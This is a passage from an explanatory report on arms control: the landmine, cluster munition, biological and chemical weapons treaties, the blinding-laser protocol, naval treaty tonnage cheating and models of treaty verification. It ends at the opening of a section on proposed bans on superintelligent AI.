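The Convention had 112 members at its Third Review Conference, held in Vientiane in September 2026. Vanuatu had joined that March. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the members agreed a new five-year action plan. The conference also condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to a Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). DanChurchAid lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed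 users in 2025 and the first half of 2026. None of the five is a member of the Convention. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87% of the reported casualties were civilians, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026).

The ban faces a more direct challenge in Mali, which is a member. Mine Action Review called for an independent investigation into allegations that cluster munitions were used there, and noted that Mali would be responsible even if Africa Corps, the Russian force it had engaged, had fired them.

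Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Urges International Support to Clear Thai-Dropped M-Series Cluster Bomb Remnants* (2026) reports that Cambodia's mine action centre found unexploded M85s, M42s and M46s after Thai attacks in July and December 2025. Thailand has confirmed that it used cluster munitions. By mid-September 2026, duds of the three types had caused ten casualties in total. Without a count of the M85s fired, nobody can calculate what share of them failed.

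## Bans on using and possessing whole classes of weapon

The Mine Ban Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban possession, while the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans only use and transfer. Of the four, only the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty's prohibitions apply in war as well as in peace, and members cannot attach reservations to them. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. They can ask the other members for more time to clear land, but not to destroy stocks. Within 180 days of joining, and every year after that, each member must report what mines it holds, where its minefields are and how many mines it has destroyed.

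Nobody inspects arsenals to check these reports, and in the treaty's first 25 years its members never sent a fact-finding mission. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of campaign groups, does much of the monitoring and publishes the annual *Landmine Monitor*.

In 2025 Thailand used its right to demand an explanation from another member, Cambodia. On July 16 a mine injured three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border. Thailand said the mine was newly laid and of a type its own forces had never stocked. Eight days later it asked Cambodia for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia replied in October. By then the two countries had fought for four days, and mines had injured more Thai soldiers. Cambodia denies laying new mines and says these were old ones on its own territory. A mine expert who examined photographs thought they had been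 in the ground for a few months at most. A year later the *Landmine Monitor* still could not identify who was responsible for new mines in the area, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stocks. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still hold mines. Another 62 members keep some for training and research, and Bangladesh and Finland each reported more than 12,000. Governments report these totals themselves, but a government that wanted to keep a secret stockpile could have stayed outside the treaty.

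Clearance has been slower. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. But of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working on clearance for at least 20 years. Members removed 1,115 square kilometres from their lists of suspected minefields in 2024, but teams ruled out 80% of that area by studying records and interviewing residents, without searching the ground. According to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), clearance teams searched and cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines.

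More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) listed 12 producers, all outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing the mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with this decline and with a "virtual end" to transfers. The treaty probably deserves much of the credit but not all of it, since the United States had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed.

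### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on December 27, 2025. Finland followed on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. Lebanon joined in the same period, so membership has fallen by four, from 166 to 162.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states argued that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border, but the Latvian and Estonian commanders had recently seen no such need. In January 2024 the Latvian army advised against leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Its commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that modern weapons could achieve the same effect or more. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. The Finnish forces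 had written in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability. Russia's army changed little in the three months between the Estonian assessment and the ministers' statement, but Europeans became less confident of American protection, which may have mattered more.

The five states left lawfully, because the treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice. Ukraine could not use this option, because if a state is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, relying on a general rule that lets states escape a treaty when circumstances fundamentally change. It argued that it had joined because of the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994. ICBL replies that Ukraine knew it was accepting a ban that applied in every war, whoever started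 it. The treaty's withdrawal clause supports this reply, since the wartime restriction would be pointless if a state under attack could suspend its obligations instead.

New production of anti-personnel mines may do more lasting damage than countries leaving the treaty. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make the mines again. Social media posts suggest that companies and individuals in Ukraine already make them, which the treaty forbids.

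### Who causes the casualties

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports 1,955 deaths. The *Landmine Monitor* recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine in 2013. The 2025 total averages 19 a day.

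These figures are a poor measure of how well members have kept the treaty, because they include casualties from shells, bomblets and other munitions that the treaty does not cover. In 2024, improvised mines caused 33% of the casualties and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 25%. Other munitions and unidentified devices caused the rest. The *Landmine Monitor* also sorts casualties by the country where they happened, which is often not the country whose forces laid the mine.

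The table also lists the likely origin of most of the munitions. The figures for Myanmar and Syria are final. The others come from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data June 2026* (2026) and may be much too low, since the preliminary figure for Myanmar in the same document was only 745.

| Place | Treaty member | Casualties in 2025 | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | No | 1,891 | Army and armed groups |
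| Syria | No | 1,602 | Assad government and armed groups |
| Afghanistan | Yes | 497 | Earlier wars, including Taliban mines |
| Palestine | Yes | 319 | Mostly Israeli munitions in Gaza |
| Nigeria | Yes | 296 | Jihadist groups |
| Ukraine | Yes | 275 | Mostly Russian forces |
| Sudan | Yes | 172 | Both sides in the civil war |
| Yemen | Yes | 164 | Mostly the Houthi movement |
| Colombia | Yes | 136 | Guerrilla and criminal groups |

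Half of all recorded casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. In most of the member states listed, non-members or armed groups laid or fired most of the munitions. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that armed groups had used mines in at least 13 countries in 2024 and early 2025.

Members' own forces probably account for a small share of the recorded casualties from newly laid mines. Ukraine is the only member whose recent use the *Landmine Monitor* has confirmed, though it cannot measure the scale of that use. Even if Ukrainian mines had caused every casualty recorded in Ukraine, that would be about 4% of the world total. However, this count probably misses many soldiers at the front, who are the people Ukrainian mines are most likely to hit. Another member, Yemen, acknowledged in 2013 that a breach had occurred during the 2011 uprising, when government troops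 mined an area near the capital.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment for using them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose because medicine needs the same organisms. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

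Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. They did not have to declare what they had or let anyone observe the process. Since 1987 they have exchanged annual reports on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes, but the convention does not require these reports, and for many years fewer than half the members sent one. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

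The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while it was joining the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

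An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official account plausible, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Animals had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

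Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, well over a decade into the violation. Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on mutual visits in 1992, but these ended within a few years and never included Russia's main military laboratories. The United States maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. South Africa, another member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

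Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching a determined violator. Their doubt about catching violators was reasonable for small programmes, because the fermenter that produces a vaccine can also produce a weapon, and a government can keep a few frozen vials and grow the rest when it wants them, so inspectors may find no stockpile. The argument is weaker for a programme as large as the Soviet one. British and American experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw chambers for testing explosive devices and far more production capacity than vaccines required.

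### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as one unless the holder has it for a permitted use and in a suitable quantity. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine to treat water, but using it in a barrel bomb is illegal. The convention also bans tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use it.

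A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to confirm the declaration and monitor the destruction. It also carries out routine inspections at civilian plants, roughly 240 a year before the pandemic. The convention lists chemicals of concern in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The first schedule includes nerve agents such as sarin. A member may hold no more than one tonne of first-schedule chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection.

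Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of it. The two largest holders, Russia and the United States, missed both the original deadline of 2007 and the latest possible extension, 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The delays were at least visible, because inspectors knew how much remained.

Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory to look for undeclared weapons. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, and it may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A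 government that did would risk helping the accused state if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them within a year, during a civil war. But the declaration was incomplete: inspectors found traces of agents that Syria had not listed, and most of their questions were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

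The attacks also continued. UN and OPCW investigators attributed several of them to government forces, including the sarin attack of April 2017 on Khan Shaykhun, which killed more than 80 people. Russia then used its veto to end the joint investigation. In 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, but neither step disarmed Assad. After his fall, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine beyond those his government had declared.

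Other members have been accused since. Britain holds Russia responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The attack targeted a former Russian spy, and a local woman later died. In 2020 a nerve agent of the same family, Novichok, poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands say that Russian troops in Ukraine have used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Russia denies all these charges. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's army of using chemical weapons, which Sudan denies.

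The convention has removed nearly all the chemical weapons that armies once stockpiled. It has been much less effective at stopping governments from keeping a few tonnes or turning ordinary industrial chemicals into weapons.

### Blinding lasers

The protocol on blinding lasers dates from October 1995, before any army was known to have put such a weapon into regular service. Lasers are unusually effective against sight because the lens of the eye can focus the light entering a 7 mm pupil onto a spot on the retina about 0.02 mm across. This concentrates the light by a factor of (7/0.02)², or more than 100,000, so a beam too weak to warm the skin can destroy the retina. Binoculars and gun sights collect still more light.

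The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it requires no declarations or destruction and has no inspectors. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, although they must take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness. A dazzler may be lawful by design and still blind somebody who stands too close. Far from the source, a laser beam's intensity falls with roughly the square of the distance, so a dazzler that is safe at 300 metres can be about 100 times as intense at 30. Manuals, training and marketing would be the main evidence of what a dazzler was designed to do.

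At least two countries had working laser weapons, which is better evidence that this ban restrained someone than the lack of blinded soldiers alone. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sights. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but it changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the system the next month. A Chinese company was offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs that year, and the company's brochure advertised eye injuries at two to three kilometres. China accepted the protocol in 1998 and reportedly stopped production around 2000, after making only about two dozen.

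A sceptic can answer that neither army gave up much. Bullets and shells already put soldiers out of action, goggles can block known laser wavelengths, and no government wanted its own troops blinded. That fear is also a reason to want a ban, since giving up a weapon is safer if enemies give it up too. The timing also helped, because in 1995 neither army had large stocks of blinding lasers, units trained to use them or a doctrine that depended on them. The protocol probably tipped decisions that were already close, which is not a good reason to expect the same effect on a weapon that armies rely on.

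### Whether stigma reaches states outside a ban

Supporters of bans argue that a treaty can make a weapon so disreputable that even governments outside it hold back from using it. Mines provide the fullest evidence. In the late 1990s more than a dozen governments were laying anti-personnel mines, but by 2009 the *Landmine Monitor* could confirm use only by Myanmar and Russia. The United States never joined the treaty, yet for decades it made no new anti-personnel mines and almost never used them. Since 1997 at least 70 armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, have promised to give up these mines, although ICBL found no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025.

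Votes at the United Nations are weaker evidence. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the annual resolution that supports the Mine Ban Treaty, Russia voted against it, and 14 abstained. Singapore voted in favour while defending the right of states to acquire mines for self-defence. Myanmar has supported the resolution every year since 2022, while its army has laid more mines than before.

Denials are somewhat more informative. The Soviet Union disguised its germ factories, and Assad's government insisted that its opponents had staged the chemical attacks. Governments that lie about a weapon presumably expect consequences if others believe they have it. That prospect did not stop either government, and secrecy made the violations harder to prove.

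Sceptics reply that bans mainly bind states that have little need for the weapon. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it had thousands of nuclear ones. India, Pakistan, Israel and the two Koreas, which all face hostile neighbours across a land border, have stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Five European states voted for the UN resolution and condemned Russia's mines, then left the treaty when they felt threatened.

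Finland is a partial exception. It has a border of more than 1,300 km with Russia and had long planned to defend it with mines, but it joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. This was a real sacrifice, and Finland kept to it for more than 13 years. The commanders' assessments also complicate the sceptics' account. If mines really were of little use to Finland, Latvia and Estonia, military need does not explain why they left the ban. It would mean that the stigma had become too weak by 2025 to stop three democracies from reclaiming a weapon their own armies had said they could do without.

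The decline in mine-laying has other possible causes, such as fewer wars between states in those years and the cost of clearing one's own minefields afterwards. But these do not easily explain why the United States avoided even mines it considered safe and lawful, so stigma probably had some effect there. That restraint was not legally binding, and Hegseth needed only a memorandum to change American policy in December 2025. To withdraw from the treaty, a member must give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members.

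## How compliance is checked and which rules have been kept

An inspector can often check a design requirement by examining one example, while a performance threshold or a limit on quantities requires measuring or counting. A possession ban is the hardest to confirm, because inspectors must establish that the weapon is absent everywhere, including at undeclared sites.

### What one find can prove

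Investigators can prove a breach of a possession ban much more easily than a breach of a limit on failure rates, because one confirmed find in a state's arsenal is enough. If a rule allows 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct, finding one live mine long after a battle does not prove a breach. Even finding 30 does not prove one until investigators know how many mines the army used, since 30 failures are 3% of 1,000 mines but 15% of 200.

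A search that finds nothing may also be weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a state could hide a stockpile at any one of 500 sites, and inspectors visit 50 at random. If the stockpile exists, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If they initially thought there was a 20% chance that the state was cheating, finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 18%. But if the state had spread a large programme over 20 of the sites, the same 50 visits would have nearly a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them. Inspections are therefore better at ruling out large programmes than small ones.

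Requiring declarations can make a limit on quantities easier to enforce. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required each side to give every long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier and report where it was based. An undeclared missile would have been evidence of a violation even if nobody had counted the rest.

### Warships that weighed more than their owners admitted

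The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited fleets without inspections. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy wanted to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament", according to the preamble in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). New battleships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches, and the treaty also capped each country's total battleship tonnage. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, did not limit how many a country could have. The navies then competed in cruisers until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruiser fleets too.

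Governments relied on spies and the press to reveal cheating, since battleships take years to build and usually stand in the open. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty assessment that inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". The Admiralty accepted that it would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to detect large ones.

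The navies mostly kept to the limits on numbers and guns while the treaties bound them. Several broke the rules on tonnage.

| Ship or class | Navy | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess | When it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia* | Italy | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% | To British officials in 1936 |
| *Mogami* class | Japan | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% | After the war |
| *Scharnhorst* | Germany | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | Publicly in 1945 |
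| *Bismarck* | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | Publicly in 1945 |

In August 1936 a fuel tank explosion forced the cruiser *Gorizia* into dry dock at Gibraltar, where British officials could examine the whole hull. They concluded that the ship was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint.

Japan reported a total of 34,000 tons for its four *Mogami*-class light cruisers, but they actually totalled about 44,000, based on the figures in Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser*. The false figure left Japan room for more ships, because the 1930 treaty allowed it only 100,450 tons of light cruisers, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The ships complied with the treaty's 6.1-inch limit on light cruisers' guns while it was in force, but Japan had designed them to take larger turrets and gave them 8-inch guns after the treaties expired.

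Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty but accepted limits in agreements with Britain. The 1937 agreement required both countries to notify each other of their full building plans at least four months in advance, according to the Nuremberg material on PHDN, a French history website. A German navy paper of February 1938, in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection, lists the actual displacement of several battleships beside the figures given to Britain. Prosecutors read these numbers out at Nuremberg on November 27, 1945, more than four years after *Bismarck* sank, according to the transcript on PHDN. *Scharnhorst* was below the 35,000-ton limit even at its true displacement, so its violation was the false report.

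The paper also shows why spies could miss an excess of 20%. A ship displaces its own weight in water, so its displacement is:

*ρ* × *L* × *B* × *T* × *C*

Here *ρ* is the density of seawater, *L* the ship's length, *B* its beam (width), *T* its draught (depth below the waterline), and *C* the share of a box with those dimensions that the hull fills. The paper gives one figure each for *Bismarck*'s length and beam but two for its draught, the actual 8.69 metres and the 7.90 metres reported to Britain. The smaller draught accounts for about half of the missing weight, and a slightly slimmer underwater hull would account for the rest. A photograph of the ship afloat doesn't clearly show its draught or the shape of its underwater hull.

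Spies could also miss far larger differences. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937, when it was no longer bound by any limit, it began building the battleship *Yamato* behind screens. *Yamato* displaced about 65,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns, but American intelligence underestimated both figures for most of the war. The treaties may have worked without inspectors partly because no country bound by them tried to cheat on that scale.

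### Design requirements that help verification

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied mainly on satellites to check whether the other was keeping to limits on its nuclear forces. Their first agreement, SALT I, barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, or whether a bomber carried long-range cruise missiles.

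SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with both problems. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. For aircraft, the treaty required "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed whether an aircraft could perform the mission the treaty limited. A bomber converted into a tanker, for instance, might have no bomb-bay doors. The United States also added a rounded fairing where the wings of its cruise-missile-carrying B-52s met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. This design requirement served only to verify another rule and did not make the bombers less dangerous.

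A similar requirement applied to missile tests. A missile in flight radios back *telemetry*, which includes data on its acceleration, its fuel use and when its stages and warheads separate. Its engineers need these data because they rarely recover the missile intact. Foreign listening stations can record the same signals and use them to estimate how much weight the missile can carry.

SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry from missile tests unless this impeded verification, but the two sides disagreed about when it did. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting more than the treaty allowed. START I, signed in 1991, set a clearer rule by requiring both sides to broadcast the data from nearly all tests without encryption and then exchange recordings.

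These arrangements have now ended. SALT II never entered into force, and the United States stopped observing it in 1986. START I expired in 2009. New START required each side to share telemetry from at most five launches a year but allowed up to 18 inspections. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process in 2023. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

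### Detection against secrecy

Most arms agreements never had such close checks. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight and found that nearly 40% had none. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Coe and Vaynman explain the scarcity of arms control by a conflict between detection and secrecy. An inspection close enough to detect cheating may also show the other side how to attack the inspected state. They set this out in a mathematical model in which one state may arm secretly and the other may monitor it. If the states value future benefits almost as much as present ones, the first state will comply when:

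[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

In this inequality, *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if it is caught cheating. *G* is what the state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

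Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect at least one in three unsuccessful efforts. If the chance is 20%, it must detect at least seven in eight. The agreement fails if inspections that thorough would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep to the deal.

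The required level of detection also depends on how much a cheater could gain. If *G* falls from 50 to 25 in the second example, detecting one effort in four is enough. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state that already has many. A total ban may therefore need the closest monitoring, even though finding a single banned item can prove a violation.

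Their clearest example of the conflict is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

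Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Iraq plausibly would have accepted the inspections, but they don't have enough evidence that this would have prevented the war. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials might have wanted war even if inspectors had been satisfied.

Between the world wars, the conflict between inspection and secrecy also helped prevent limits on armies and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so counting bombers was not enough. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out the further difficulty that governments want to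 limit military competition without restricting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. AI developers would also have commercial secrets to protect.

Negotiators can sometimes limit what an inspection reveals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive factories. The final agreement gave inspectors continuous access to one missile plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

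The Soviet leadership also decided that inspections were less dangerous than it had thought. It concluded that the armed forces were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass them but not weaken the country. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's theory, because they judge the risk to secrecy largely from what officials believed. Those beliefs can change from one government to the next even when the inspection is the same, which makes it hard to predict that a treaty will fail.

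A trusted third party could inspect a site and report only whether the state was complying. But Iraq had reason to distrust even UN inspectors. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification depends on mutual trust, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. History gives some support to Coe and Vaynman's view, since an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

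Verification can also lapse while a treaty continues, as when INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. According to American officials, Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at short range from a mobile one. Each test alone could look lawful, so American intelligence had to link the tests to the same missile.

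### Scharre and Lamberth's comparison of 44 rules

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to control weapons from ancient India to the present. Its summary table has 44 entries, each listing the weapon, the year, the type of rule, whether the rule was legally binding, what motivated it and whether it succeeded. A rule counts as successful if it restrained states' behaviour, even partially or temporarily.

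The table lists about 25 entries as successful or generally successful. Six failed outright: the medieval ban on crossbows, the 1899 ban on gas shells, the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, two attempts to control submarines, and the 1980 rules on landmines. The others had mixed, short-lived or unknown results.

Scharre and Lamberth find that rules worked best when they were clear, when the weapon had little military value compared with the harm it caused, and when few states had to agree. Complete bans generally held up better in war than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Submarines, for example, were supposed to surface and warn merchant ships before attacking, but surfacing made them easy targets for armed merchant ships. The American-Soviet treaties succeeded despite being complicated, perhaps because they had only two parties or because they mostly limited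 what each side could hold in peacetime.

Legal status seemed to matter little, and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind mattered more. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This is stronger evidence than a collection of treaties because it covers many wars in a defined period.

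Scharre and Lamberth give no rule for choosing their 44 entries, so a different selection could change the proportion of successes. The table also has no columns for military value, clarity or the number of parties, so a reader cannot use it to test whether a clear rule on a valuable weapon succeeds more often than a vague rule on a useless one. These three factors come from the accompanying case histories and from earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof.

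Hindsight can also distort judgments of a weapon's military value, since a weapon may look unimportant just because states gave it up. Some verdicts on whether a ban succeeded are generous. The table calls the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", though the exceptions include the huge Soviet programme.

The comparison is little help in choosing between bans and design requirements, because its table has no category for design requirements. The table lists the 1980 landmine protocol but not the 1996 amended version, which contains the numerical limits on self-destruction. It treats the ban on cluster munitions as complete, although, according to the accompanying text, the definition exempts some weapons that meet technical criteria.

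Scharre and Lamberth recommend that advance bans on new weapons focus on their intended use, because technical details soon become outdated. The ban on blinding lasers is their model. Focusing on intended use helps a rule last longer, but it also makes compliance harder to verify.

### The records side by side

| Rule | What is checked | By whom | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Weight and contents | Other states | Governments now read it narrowly |
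| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Jacket and expansion | Other states | No proven violations by 2003 |
| Contact mines at sea, 1907 | Disarming mechanism | Nobody | Little effect in either world war |
| Naval limits, 1922–36 | Numbers, guns and tonnage | Spies and the press | Tonnage often exceeded |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Absence of weapons | No inspectors | Large Soviet violation |
| US-Soviet nuclear limits, from 1972 | Launchers, missiles and later warheads | Satellites, later also inspectors | Mostly kept; last treaty expired in 2026 |
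| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Visibility on X-rays | Other states | No well-documented violation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Purpose of the design | Nobody | Two known programmes ended |
| Detectable mines, 1996 | Signal of 8 grammes of iron | Members' own reports | Outsiders cannot confirm compliance of large stocks |
| Self-destructing mines, 1996 | Failure rates | Members' own tests | Compliance unknown |
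| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Declared stocks and industry | OPCW inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Anti-personnel mine ban, 1997 | Absence of mines | Members' reports and campaign groups | Mostly kept; five states left |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Absence, or exempting features | Members' reports and campaign groups | Mostly kept; one state left |

The last column is a poor basis for ranking the rules. The bans on mines and cluster munitions mostly bind states that chose to give them up, while the landmine protocol also binds China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The rule on undetectable fragments banned a weapon with few advantages, whereas the nuclear treaties limited weapons on which both sides' security depended. States can also lawfully leave a treaty before doing what it forbids, as Japan did before building *Yamato*, and a count of violations does not include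 such cases.

Differences in detection rates distort the comparison further. If states break one rule 30 times and another ten times, but outsiders detect 10% of the first set of violations and 90% of the second, the record will contain three violations of the first rule and nine of the second. The second rule will then look three times worse. The Biological Weapons Convention would have had an excellent record in 1978, even though the Soviet programme was expanding at the time.

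Comparing limits within one treaty avoids some of these problems. In the 1920s and 1930s, the same navies, facing the same rivals, mostly obeyed the limits on ships and guns, which outsiders could see, but several exceeded the limits on tonnage, which outsiders could not easily measure. Some of the excess may have been accidental, since designers often underestimate a ship's final weight. But the German navy deliberately misreported displacement, recording the actual figures in one column and the figures it gave Britain in another.

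## Proposed bans on the most capable AI

Some politicians and campaigners want to outlaw *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Inspectors enforcing a ban on mines or nerve agents know what to look for, but nobody has built the systems these proposals are mainly meant to prevent. Drafters have therefore had to define them by what they could do, by traits that might lead to them, or by the computing needed to train them.

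### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

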